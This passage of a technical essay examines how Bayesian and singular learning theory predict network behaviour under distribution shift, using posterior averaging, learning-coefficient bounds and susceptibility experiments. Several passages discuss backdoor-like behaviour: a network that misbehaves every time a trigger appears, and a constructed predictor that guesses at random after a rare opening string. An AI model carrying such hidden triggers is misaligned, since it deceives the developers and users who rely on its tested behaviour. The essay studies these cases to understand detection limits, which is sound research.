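In real networks this indecision can be harmful. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain a surprising result from earlier work on a 20-layer image classifier. That work had sampled the network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and averaged the predictions. On ordinary test images the average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventionally trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, still recognizable to a person, the average got 44 percent right and the single network 69 percent.

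Izmailov and colleagues start their explanation with input features that are zero in every training example, such as some pixels near the edge of handwritten digit images. They prove that if the prior treats a first-layer weight attached to such a pixel as independent of the other weights, the weight's posterior equals its prior. This is because the likelihood does not depend on the weight, so the posterior is the prior for this weight times a distribution over the rest. The weight plays the same role as b in Model A. Ordinary training with weight decay instead approximates the weights with the highest posterior density, where this weight is zero.

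If noise later brightens the edge pixels, which were dead in training, each network in the Bayesian average multiplies the noise by random weights and passes the result on. Averaging does not cancel the effect, because the later layers are nonlinear. In a ReLU network whose other weights are bounded, a strong enough signal in one of these pixels makes the predicted class depend on the random weights instead of the image. In models that are linear in their weights, such as Bayesian linear regression, the random contributions do cancel if the prior has mean zero, so the average prediction stays sensible and only the uncertainty grows.

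The result also applies to pixels that vary. If all training inputs lie in a plane within the input space, the combination of first-layer weights perpendicular to that plane keeps its prior distribution. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image, have the same problem if the image's small patches lie in such a plane. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to images of digits. The Bayesian average and the single network were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, but only the single network was robust to noise along the 50 directions in which they vary least.

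The table compares a small fully connected network trained on digits with the Bayesian average for the same architecture.

| Test images | Single network | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The Bayesian average can beat the single network, as it did on photographs from another collection, but there it lost to an ensemble of ten separately trained networks.

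Izmailov and colleagues then gave the first-layer weights a new prior, a normal distribution with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and ε is small. Along any direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is ε, so the posterior keeps the weights near zero. In a convolutional network for digits, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It did not help much with brightness or fog, and on photographs with altered contrast the Bayesian average was still less accurate than the single network.

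The new prior also failed to help when the misleading feature was present in training. In one test, ten pixels in each training digit revealed the label, but the test digits lacked this clue. The fully connected Bayesian network classified 90.8 percent of the test digits correctly with the ordinary prior and 87.0 percent with the new one. The clue pixels vary widely in training, so the new prior allows large weights on them.

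Using the new prior means assuming that whatever never varied in training should not matter later. This is reasonable for random noise, but the training data cannot confirm it. In the coin game, the coin was always the same distance from the right-hand end in training, and an agent that ignored that distance would run past a coin placed elsewhere.

### Is a trained network a draw from the posterior?

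If gradient descent sampled from the posterior, the posterior would give the probability of each policy a developer might end up with. Early work linked the two under strong conditions. With a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) tunes these fluctuations to approximate the posterior near that optimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers the choice between minima. A posterior sample falls in each minimum with probability proportional to its evidence, which is the posterior mass around it before normalization. Stochastic gradient descent would do the same if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in all directions. In Model A, the noise along b is zero, so this condition fails in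 the direction that determines the off-distribution answer.

Making the noise very small does not solve the problem either. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical study of how transformers learn to copy tokens, considers training that adds random noise to every weight. It notes that the order in which the noise goes to zero and the training time goes to infinity matters. With any such noise, however weak, a long enough run samples the posterior regardless of where it started, whereas a run without noise stays wherever the slope of the loss leads it. In Model A, even very weak noise of this kind would eventually spread b over its whole prior.

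The best-known direct comparison is encouraging for inputs like those in training. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network for each experiment. In the main experiment, each copy trained on 10,000 images of digits until it classified all of them correctly as even or odd. They then recorded how each copy labeled 100 further images and treated each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists of labels as a different function. For the posterior, they used a Gaussian process, which describes very wide networks with random weights.

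A function's posterior probability and the probability that training found it usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function was only about 10⁻³⁰. The same few dozen functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both methods. Switching to Adam or several other optimizers made little difference. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for functions that generalize well is mostly present before training, in the architecture and the starting distribution.

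However, the 100 images came from the same collection as the training images. Two networks that label them identically count as one function even if they disagree about every image with ink at the edge. The agreement is therefore weak evidence about solutions that differ only outside the support of the training distribution. The corresponding test on the bracket task would compare the share of trained networks that follow each rule with the posterior probability of that rule, but nobody has run it.

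Later work follows networks through training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the working hypothesis that the solutions stochastic gradient descent tends to reach by training step t resemble those with high posterior probability at some sample size n that grows with t, though they do not claim an exact match. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis's qualitative predictions on small transformers. Each input was a sequence of 16 noisy examples of a linear rule from a fixed list of M rules, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it.

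Two methods do well at this task. Ridge regression estimates the rule from the examples alone, so it also works for new rules. The memorizing method looks for the best match among the M known rules, which gives a lower training loss but fails on new rules. With M between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorizing method, so their performance on new rules improved and then got worse. Consistent with this, the estimated λ of the memorizing method rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the networks began to approach ridge regression first. A posterior would also favor the simpler method first and the one with lower training loss later.

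But Bayesian theory also predicts that, for any finite M, the memorizing method eventually replaces ridge regression. When M was 362 or more, the networks never moved away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, including too little training, too little capacity, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but leave the question open.

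Grokking, or delayed generalization, raises another difficulty for the hypothesis. Because the training set is fixed, n and the posterior's preference stay the same, but the network still moves from one solution to another. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ to rank the solutions and attributes the timing of the move to the optimizer. Across 100 runs on addition modulo 53, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums climbed. This is consistent with training moving toward the solution the posterior prefers, but the analysis covers only which solution is preferred, and a full theoretical link to stochastic gradient descent is still missing.

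*Almost Bayesian* (2025) links training to the Bayesian posterior by modeling late training as diffusion through a porous material. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that the weights settle into a version of the posterior reweighted by how easily training can reach each region. They trained many copies of a small network to separate two groups of points and compared the final weights with approximate posterior samples. Training favored one cluster of solutions more strongly than the posterior did. After the reweighting, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a divergence of 0.009. The match is partly due to fitting, since they chose the length scale in the formula by comparing how well different values fit.

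Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume that training reaches an approximate steady state, do not fully model optimizers like Adam, and approximate diffusion with a single rate for all directions. But the diffusion rate along a weight like b is zero, so there is no steady state to compare with the posterior. The evidence that trained networks resemble posterior draws is therefore strongest where solutions differ on data like the training data, and weakest for exact ties, where the prior or the starting weights determine the solution.

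### One network, one policy

Even if trained networks were exact samples from the posterior, the average would be a poor guide to how any one of them behaves. Suppose networks that misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears make up 1 percent of the posterior. The Bayesian average then predicts a 1 percent chance of misbehavior each time the trigger appears. But a company that deploys one network has a 1 percent chance of getting one that misbehaves every time and a 99 percent chance of getting one that never does. If the company runs a million copies, they all have the same weights, so either all of them misbehave or none do. Similarly, the average score across the bracket networks described few individual networks well.

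Averaging two policies may also produce a policy unlike either. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor, with half of the posterior on "go left" and half on "go right". If we average the action probabilities at every step, the agent moves left or right at random each time. It needs about 100 moves on average to get ten squares from where it started, while a network with either policy needs ten. Someone testing the averaged agent could wrongly conclude that the training data produce aimless agents, when every trained network would move consistently in one direction. Drawing one network from the posterior at the start and following it throughout would avoid this, but the agent would then be following a single policy instead of an average.

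The Bayesian average's uncertainty could still be useful as a warning. On the excluded bracket strings, a posterior with substantial weight on both rules gives a probability well away from 0 and 1, while each network that implements a single rule answers confidently. But the warning appears only if the sampled solutions disagree. Ten networks trained on Model A's data with enough weight decay would all end with b near 0 and agree about the new input. This agreement would come from the shared weight decay, because the data allow any value of b.

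## What can singular learning theory prove when the data distribution changes?

Singular learning theory can bound a Bayesian learner's error on shifted data if training covered every input that occurs in use, but not for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, where the error may never shrink. A 2025 result drops the assumption that all the data come from one distribution. However, it bounds the learner's total error only while correct answers keep arriving, and a deployed network with frozen weights does not receive them.

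### Where λ/n comes from

The λ/n result for new data from the training distribution, mentioned at the start, follows from the free energy of the whole weight space. The Bayesian probability of example n+1 is the posterior's unnormalized mass after n+1 examples divided by its mass after n. Taking logarithms gives an identity from Watanabe's 2022 review:

expected loss on example n+1 = E[F after n+1 examples] − E[F after n examples].

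The expected free energy grows like n·L + λ log n − (m−1) log log n, where L is the lowest average loss and m the multiplicity. One more example therefore raises it by about

L + λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n).

The subtraction is only a heuristic, because the bounded terms in the expansion might change by more than λ/n from one example to the next. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) presents the same formula as established for networks that can represent the correct outputs exactly. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the excess is 0.0001 nats. A multiplicity of 5 would lower it by only 0.3 percent.

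The identity requires example n+1 to come from the same distribution as the first n. If it comes from a different distribution, the second free energy is computed on a mixed sample, and the formula no longer applies.

### Inputs that are more common in use

The simplest extension covers covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. Let t(x) and u(x) be the probabilities of input x in training and in use, and let M be the largest value of u(x)/t(x). Let k(x) be the learner's expected excess loss on x, which is never negative if the network can represent the correct outputs. Then

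error in use = Σ u(x)·k(x) = Σ (u(x)/t(x))·t(x)·k(x) ≤ M·Σ t(x)·k(x) ≈ M·λ/n.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) describes this kind of reweighting as the classical way to extend guarantees to shifted data. If M is 1,000, a feature found in 1 in 100,000 training inputs may appear in 1 in 100 inputs during use. With λ = 100 and a million examples, the error in use is at most 0.1 nats. If every input has one correct answer, the learner can give that answer less than half the probability on at most 14 percent of inputs in use and about 1 in 7,000 in training.

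A finite M also means that λ is no larger under the new distribution than under the training distribution. Every setting of the weights has an excess loss in use of at most M times its excess loss in training, so all the weights with excess training loss up to ε/M have an excess loss of at most ε in use. The volume of weights with excess loss up to ε in use is therefore at least c·(ε/M)^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the training value, so it cannot shrink faster than ε^λ. λ can be smaller under the new distribution. If x₂ varies when Model A is trained and is always 0 in use, λ falls from 1 to 1/2. In the reverse case it rises from 1/2 to 1, but then M is infinite.

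The bound can be weak even when M is finite. If the network cannot represent the correct outputs, even its best weights have some error, and the bound multiplies that error by M. If that error is 0.01 nats in training and M is 1,000, the bound allows an error of 10 nats in use, and more data would not lower this limit.

M can also be very large for shifts that look mild. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, give a formula for M when inputs are normally distributed. Suppose the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the inputs in use have standard deviation 0.5. M is then 3.9 if the mean in use is 1 and about 800 if it is 3. If the two standard deviations are equal, any difference in means makes M infinite, even though every input has positive density in training. M also multiplies across independent features.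 If each of a thousand features takes values that are at most 1 percent more likely in use than in training, each has an M of 1.01 and together they have an M of about 21,000.

The bound assumes that the learner's mistakes fall on exactly the inputs that become more common, so actual errors may be much smaller. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* studies why ordinary training often handles covariate shift better than expected. For predictions from a pair of features, it derives a bound that, in the best case, depends only on the shift in the distribution of the more complex feature, so changes in the correlation between the two features do not affect it.

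### The same λ, a much larger error

λ alone does not determine the error under shift. Take Model A, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, and let x₂ be 1 on one training input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. In use, x₂ is always 1. M is then 1,000, and λ is 1 under both distributions. On new training inputs the expected error is 1/n. If λ determined the error in use, that would be 1/n as well.

The true error is about 500/n, so the density-ratio bound of 1,000/n is within a factor of two of it. This model is regular, and *Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* cites a known formula for regular models whose data and targets have different distributions. The error is 1/(2n) times the trace of the product of two matrices, the inverse of the Fisher information for the training data and the Fisher information for the new data. (Fisher information measures how sharply the data determine the weights.)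 Here the training matrix has 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and the new one has 1 and 1, so the trace is 1 + 1,000.

Free energy accounts for the difference. Let p be the share of training inputs with x₂ = 1. The data determine a from n examples and b from only pn of them, so the free energy grows like

½ log n + ½ log(pn) = log n + ½ log p,

plus a constant. The share p appears only in the bounded term. Another example from the training distribution leaves p the same on average, so the bounded term cancels and λ/n = 1/n remains. An example from the new distribution raises p by about 1/n. Since p is only 0.001, this raises ½ log p by about 500/n, and the bounded term accounts for nearly all of the error.

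*Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error When Training and Test Distributions Are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe, Watanabe and colleagues, 2007) gives a general analysis. It proves an upper bound on the Bayesian error under a change of distribution and shows that lower-order terms, which can be ignored without a shift, are important when there is one. It also proposes a variant of stochastic complexity, another name for free energy, for choosing models and hyperparameters under a particular shift. In *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift*, Yamazaki and Watanabe (2007) report experiments on singular models that support the theory. They also observed that the model's basis function, the elementary function from which it builds its outputs, matters a great deal in some cases.

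These findings weaken the case for ranking networks by λ when the data will change. Developers can estimate the shifted error better if they know how the distribution will change. One method weights each training example by u(x)/t(x), so that the weighted training set resembles the data in use. *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion* (2021) extends one of Watanabe's estimators of prediction error to this kind of weighted learning. The extended estimator needs only one run of a posterior sampler and is asymptotically unbiased for regular and singular models. Like the bound, it is uninformative when u(x) is positive and t(x) is zero, because there is no training example to weight.

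Munn and Wei apply the density-ratio argument to fine-tuning. Suppose that a pretrained network has loss K₀ and local learning coefficient λ₀ on the pretraining data, and that developers then fine-tune it on s new examples. Let K₁ be the lowest loss on the new task among nearby weights, and λ₁ the local coefficient for that task. Munn and Wei prove that

K₁ + λ₁·(log s)/s ≤ M·K₀ + D + λ₀·(log s)/s.

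M now compares the joint probabilities of inputs and outputs. D measures how much the correct outputs differ between the two tasks, and it is zero under covariate shift. The proof assumes λ₁ ≤ λ₀. Under covariate shift, this follows from the volume argument above if M is finite and the network fits the pretraining data exactly.

One study tested whether a network's free energy, estimated from pretraining data alone, predicts its accuracy after fine-tuning on new classes. It used 85 image classifiers pretrained on 64 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on 20 other classes. Lower free energy went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82. The correlation was −0.89 when the fine-tuning set had five examples of each of five classes. Two other measures, geometric complexity and neural collapse, correlated less well with accuracy in both tests.

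The proposition does not explain this success, because the 20 classes never occurred in pretraining, which makes M infinite. The result is an observed pattern in how well networks adapt to new training data. It does not show how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs without retraining.

### Inputs that training cannot produce

When some inputs in use lie outside the support of the training distribution, M is infinite and the bound gives no limit on the error. A better proof would not help, because the training data may contain no information about those inputs. In the original Model A, where x₂ is always 0 in training, the posterior for b equals its prior at every sample size. Suppose the prior for b is a standard normal distribution and the correct output at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is 3. The Bayesian error on that input then stays at 2.3 nats as n grows, while the error on the training distribution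 falls like 1/(2n). Any general bound that shrinks as n grows therefore has to exclude such shifts.

Model A satisfies all the conditions behind λ/n. One of them, the variance condition that failed in Nagayasu and Watanabe's example, requires all the best weights to make the same predictions. Troiani and Murfet (2026) point out in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that these predictions need to agree only with probability one under the true data distribution. Solutions that disagree only on inputs outside its support therefore meet the condition.

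*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states that low error in training implies low error elsewhere only if we assume some relation between the two settings. One such assumption is that M is finite, and it fails for the excluded bracket strings and for game levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end.

### A bound for any sequence of inputs

*From SLT to AIT* (Lucius Bushnaq, 2025) instead adapts a standard argument about Solomonoff induction to neural networks. The learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts a yes-or-no label for each, then sees the correct label and updates its posterior over the weights. An unknown program, possibly a random one, generates the labels. The inputs can come in any order and from any source, so the distribution may change at any point.

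Choose any setting of the weights w* as a reference and any tolerance ε. For every number of examples N,

total loss of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + N·ε + total loss of w*.

All three terms are in bits. C(w*, ε) is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior probability of the weights whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input and for both labels. The proof takes four steps.

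1. The learner's total loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole list of labels. That probability is an average over all weights, weighted by the prior.
2. Discard every setting of the weights that does not match w*. This can only lower the average, because the discarded terms are never negative.
3. Each remaining setting gives the list of labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. These settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the prior.
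4. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C)·2^(−Nε) times the probability from w*. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

No step of the proof depends on where the inputs came from. If C is 1,000 bits at ε = 0.0001, the learner's total loss over a million predictions exceeds that of w* by at most 1,100 bits, or about 0.001 bits per prediction. The bound holds for every w* and ε at once, so whichever choice gives the lowest bound limits the learner's loss. Bushnaq derives it for a uniform prior over a box of weights and notes that the same argument works for other priors, such as a normal one.

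The drawback is that the matching condition is stricter. We can see how much it adds in a version of Model A with a yes-or-no label whose log-odds are a·x₁ + b·x₂. The prior on a and b is uniform between −5 and 5, and the tolerance is 0.01 nats.

| Inputs on which weights must match | Condition on the weights | Share of the prior | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 only | a within about 0.01 | about 0.002 | about 9 bits |
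| x₂ anywhere from −1 to 1 | changes in a and b total at most about 0.01 | about 0.000002 | about 19 bits |

The extra 10 bits are needed to fix b. Restricting the set of inputs reduces that number. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never receive images above a certain brightness, so the matching condition doesn't have to hold for those images.

An early version of the essay included a guess that C would tend to be smaller than the corresponding quantity for the training distribution. The revised version corrects this to "as large as or larger". The correction is easy to check when w* gives the correct probabilities, because weights that match w* within ε on every input are then a subset of the weights whose average excess training loss is at most ε.

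The bound is looser than λ/n even when the data distribution doesn't change. A small change in a weight usually changes log-probabilities in proportion to its size, but raises the average excess loss in proportion to its square. Halving ε therefore adds one bit to C for each weight that the data determine in the ordinary way, compared with half a bit in the learning coefficient. With the best choice of ε, the learner's total excess loss is at most about log₂ N bits per such weight, twice the ½·log₂ N that singular learning theory gives for independent data.

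### Volume and program length

In Solomonoff induction, the length of the shortest program that predicts well takes the place of C. Bushnaq asks whether switching between the two kinds of learner adds only a constant to the total loss. If so, the earlier analogy between networks and programs would become precise.

In one direction the answer is probably yes. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate a neural network, so a learner that averages over programs should do about as well as one that averages over weights. Troiani and Murfet have since proved a closely related result for Solomonoff induction without limits on time or memory. They built a program that draws a network's weights at random, a few more digits at a time, and generates data from them. It draws enough digits to keep the error in log-probability at step t to at most 1/t², so the total error never exceeds π²/6, about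 1.6 nats. For every possible string of data, the loss of Solomonoff induction is therefore at most the free energy of the Bayesian model plus a constant that depends on the model's description. The model must meet some conditions, including that its probabilities are computable and do not come arbitrarily close to zero.

This inequality needs no assumption about where the data come from. λ enters only at the next step, when Troiani and Murfet replace the free energy with λ log n and its companion terms, which requires independent data from one distribution. The comparison of losses therefore still holds when the distribution shifts, but the expression in terms of λ does not.

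The other direction is harder to prove. Bushnaq conjectures that a network learner would do as well as any short program up to a constant, but doubts it. The claim is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since a family of polynomials would count as one. It might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because they can simulate a general computer, but Bushnaq's attempt at a proof failed. According to comments on the essay, the proof requires that weights a short program does not need be free to take any value. A ReLU neuron with a very negative bias stays inactive, so its other weights can vary widely, but not over their whole range, and the bias has to stay negative. Each unused neuron therefore adds some description length, and the bound multiplies the program's length by more than 1. With a multiplier of 2, a 100-bit program would have the prior weight of a 200-bit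 one.

### When correct answers stop arriving

Bushnaq's bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs, just as a limit on total error left the first emerald after t unpredictable. In the yes-or-no Model A, the learner has not yet lost the part of the 19 bits that belongs to b after a million examples with x₂ = 0, and it may lose those bits once x₂ starts to vary. In a large network, a policy for unseen situations could take hundreds of bits to specify. If 700 bits of the bound remained, the learner could give the correct answer a probability of only 0.1 percent in 70 predictions, all of them after the shift.

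This is still a strong guarantee if someone corrects the learner after each mistake. Suppose Nested is the right rule for brackets and, after training, the posterior favors Equal-Count by 1,000 to 1. On the first excluded string, the learner gives the correct label a probability of about 0.001 and loses about 10 bits. The label then rules out Equal-Count, so the learner makes almost no further errors and its total loss stays near 10 bits.

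Suppose the posterior is frozen at the end of training, as a network is when a company deploys it. The learner then loses 10 bits on every excluded string, or 100,000 bits over 10,000 strings. The bound does not apply because the learner never receives the labels. A single network that follows Equal-Count would be wrong on all 10,000 strings. One mistake may also be too many if the network controls something important.

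Language models fall between these cases because their weights are frozen in use, but they adapt to the text in front of them, which can include corrections. Li and Teng (2026) analyze predictors of this type in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. In their model, training first draws an environment, such as a particular task, and then draws a sequence of data from it. The ideal predictor is a Bayesian mixture of all the environments that uses the sequence so far to infer which one it is in. For an environment with probability w in training, the ideal predictor's total squared error over an unlimited sequence is at most of order log(1/w).

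A trained network only approximates this ideal. Let η be the number of bits by which its expected total log loss on training sequences exceeds the ideal. Li and Teng prove that its error in the environment can be as large as order log(1/w) + η/w, and that no better general bound exists. But averaged over environments in their training proportions, the approximation adds only an error of order η. A network can therefore do very badly in a rare environment even if it does very well on benchmarks that resemble its training mixture.

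Li and Teng prove that the bound is tight by constructing what is in effect a backdoor. Their predictor guesses at random for η/q symbols after an opening string that has probability q in training. Each guess adds at most one bit of expected loss, and only with probability q, so the training loss rises by at most η. With η = 0.001 and an opening string that occurs once in a billion sequences, the predictor can guess at random a million times in a row. This proves that such predictors exist within the allowed loss, but not that training tends to produce them.

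They also prove a version of the density-ratio bound. If no environment is more than M times as likely in use as in training, the average error in use is at most of order log M + M·η. The first term is small because the ideal predictor adapts quickly to an unexpected environment. The second grows in proportion to M because training hardly penalizes poor approximation where data are rare. With η = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the two terms are about 10 and 100. With M = 1,000,000, they are about 20 and 100,000.

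These bounds depend on how much of the training data came from each environment, and neither λ nor any other measure of degeneracy appears in them. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add targeted or synthetic data for important but rare tasks. Raising an environment's share from one in a billion to one in a million cuts the η/w term by a factor of a thousand for the same η, but developers can do this only for environments they have thought of.

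## Can varying the data reveal what the learning coefficient misses?

Varying the data can separate two solutions that have the same learning coefficient λ, provided they use their weights differently on some input in the measurement. Researchers have two main tools for this. Refined learning coefficients measure λ for one part of a network, or on data the researcher chooses. Susceptibilities measure how an average over the posterior responds when the data distribution shifts slightly. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that push networks toward one rule or the other, although both rules label those strings correctly. But neither tool detects a weight that no input in the measurement uses.

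### Learning coefficients for one component or one kind of data

The ordinary local learning coefficient covers all the weights and the whole training distribution. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed both. Their weight-refined coefficient freezes every weight outside one component, such as an attention head, and lets only the component's weights v move. Their data-refined coefficient replaces the training loss with L′, the average loss on another distribution q′. With both changes together, the refined coefficient is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of weights v near v* with

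L′(u*, v) − L′(u*, v*) ≤ ε

shrinks as ε goes to zero. Here v* are the component's trained weights and u* are the frozen ones. To estimate it, the sampler described earlier moves only v and computes its losses on data from q′. Elliott and colleagues computed a data-refined coefficient when they re-estimated λ on levels with the cheese in the corner.

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads each. They sorted the heads by function. Some attend to the previous token and some to the current one. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The remaining heads mostly memorize common combinations of tokens. When the team grouped the curves of each head's coefficient over training by shape alone, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher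 coefficients had memorized more combinations, while heads with lower ones followed simple procedures such as matching brackets.

The network's two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but on computer code one had a much higher coefficient than the other. The team then disabled each head in turn. The predictions that suffered most without the head with the higher coefficient on code tended to involve punctuation and special characters. So two heads with nearly the same λ on the training distribution had specialized differently, and measuring λ on code revealed the difference. The example compares parts of a single network, and code was probably familiar to that network, since its training data, the Pile, includes code.

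On unfamiliar data the refined coefficient may not exist. Its definition requires that no nearby weights have lower loss on q′ than the trained weights, and training pushes toward this only on the training distribution. In Model A, f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ and x₂ is always 0 in training. Suppose q′ contains only the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, with correct output 3. The refined coefficient is then 1/2 for a network with b = 3, but it doesn't exist for a network with b = 0, because moving b toward 3 lowers the loss. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for language models, the estimator would return about −23 for the network with b = 0.

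A negative estimate is a useful warning, but we got it only by supplying the correct answer. We could have seen the same problem with much less work from the network's excess loss of 4.5 on that input. If we don't know the correct answer and use the network's own output instead, the estimate is 0.045 for both networks.

### How susceptibilities work

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the idea of a susceptibility from physics, where it describes, for example, how much a material's magnetization changes in response to a weak magnetic field. For a neural network, the disturbance is a small change in the data. Suppose we mix a share h of a probe distribution q′ into the training distribution q:

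q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

We also choose an observable φ, which can be any function of the weights, and write ⟨φ⟩_h for its average over the posterior when the data come from q_h. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ)·d⟨φ⟩_h/dh.

Baker and colleagues prove that

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL], where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

L′ is the loss on the probe distribution, L is the loss on the training distribution, and the covariance is over the posterior for the original data. The formula holds because mixing in the probe adds h·ΔL(w) to the loss, which multiplies the posterior probability of each w by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)). Weights that have a high loss on the probe become less probable, so if they also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls.

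The covariance formula lets us predict the response to a change in the data without training a new network. A sampler draws weights near the trained network, and we compute φ and the probe loss for each draw. We can reuse these draws for any number of probes, including probes that are a single token in its context. The response to a larger distribution is the average of the responses to its tokens.

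The usual observable is the increase in training loss when only one component's weights move. The estimated weight-refined learning coefficient is nβ times the posterior average of this increase. Susceptibilities are therefore closely related to how quickly that coefficient changes as the data changes.

### What susceptibilities find inside language models

Baker and colleagues computed the susceptibility of every attention head in the same small language model to many thousands of tokens from different kinds of text. They looked for patterns in the results using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most.

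The largest component accounted for over 95 percent of the variation. All heads shared it, and it mostly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. The next component accounted for less than 2 percent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The heads in this circuit span two layers and work together to continue repeated sequences. In the data, the same component separated repeated sequences from word endings. The split between heads appeared in all four training runs the team examined, which is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect real internal structure. However, researchers had already identified the circuit by other means, so this tested the method on a known case.

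Wang and Murfet then used the component to change the circuit. They trained new copies of the model, four for each setting, and multiplied the loss on the tokens most strongly associated with repetition by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With 2 and 4 they formed earlier than usual, and models trained with 4 often had three, while ordinary models typically had one. The change also affected how the model responded to other patterns, such as parts of words and numbers. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

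In a larger survey, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured responses to 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. Tokens with similar responses formed 510 interpretable clusters. One contained exponents of 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained commas in lists of email addresses. The same punctuation mark could belong to different clusters depending on its use. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

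The match suggests that two quite different methods detect much of the same structure. The other half of the clusters may reflect structure that sparse autoencoders miss or that the 70-million-weight model represents differently, or they may be artifacts.

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using Chen and Murfet's modes, which are patterns that a distribution of text can be split into. Two tokens produce similar responses if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, and the model can distinguish patterns only if it has learned them. The clusters therefore show how a model handles the kinds of text it has learned, but not how it would respond to a trigger that never occurred in the sampled text.

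In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which occupied squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top, with average densities from 0.35 to 0.6. The susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn the path rule more easily from sparser grids, and networks retrained with more of them did learn it faster. All the probes came from the range of densities in the training data.

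### Steering the bracket networks

The bracket task tests our question better because the Nested and Equal-Count rules fit the training strings equally well. Wang and Murfet asked whether changing the proportions of the training strings could determine which rule a network learns.

If the posterior favors solutions with lower λ, then making Equal-Count's coefficient higher relative to Nested's should favor Nested. Let χ_N(x) be the susceptibility of the loss near a Nested solution to the training string x, and χ_EQ(x) the same quantity near an Equal-Count solution. For small changes, and if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large, the most efficient way to favor Nested is to change the weight of each string in proportion to

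χ_EQ(x) − χ_N(x).

They took 30 of the two- and three-layer networks that Li and colleagues had trained and computed each one's susceptibility to each of 1,024 training strings. They then averaged the results separately over the three networks that scored highest on the excluded strings and the three that scored lowest. On the scale from 0 for Equal-Count to 100 for Nested, the highest three all scored about 91 and the lowest three scored 11, 0.1 and 0. The strings with the largest gaps between the two averages fell into two recognizable types.

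- **Almost nested** strings would nest correctly if we removed two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `()))`. Their susceptibilities were higher for Nested networks, so adding more of them should favor Equal-Count.
- **Almost equal** strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their path spends at least as many steps below its starting height as above it, as in `)())`. Their susceptibilities were higher for Equal-Count networks, so adding more of them should favor Nested.

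Both rules label all of these strings False, so adding them leaves the two rules tied. Some strings labeled True had slightly larger gaps than the almost equal ones, but Wang and Murfet could not see what those strings had in common and did not use them.

They then built two new training sets. In the Almost Nested set, they replaced 36,600 of the original 100,000 False strings with two copies each of 18,300 new almost nested strings. In the Almost Equal set, they removed 67,100 False strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new almost equal strings. They re-estimated λ for 15 of the original networks on each set and trained 100 new networks on each, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orderings of the data.

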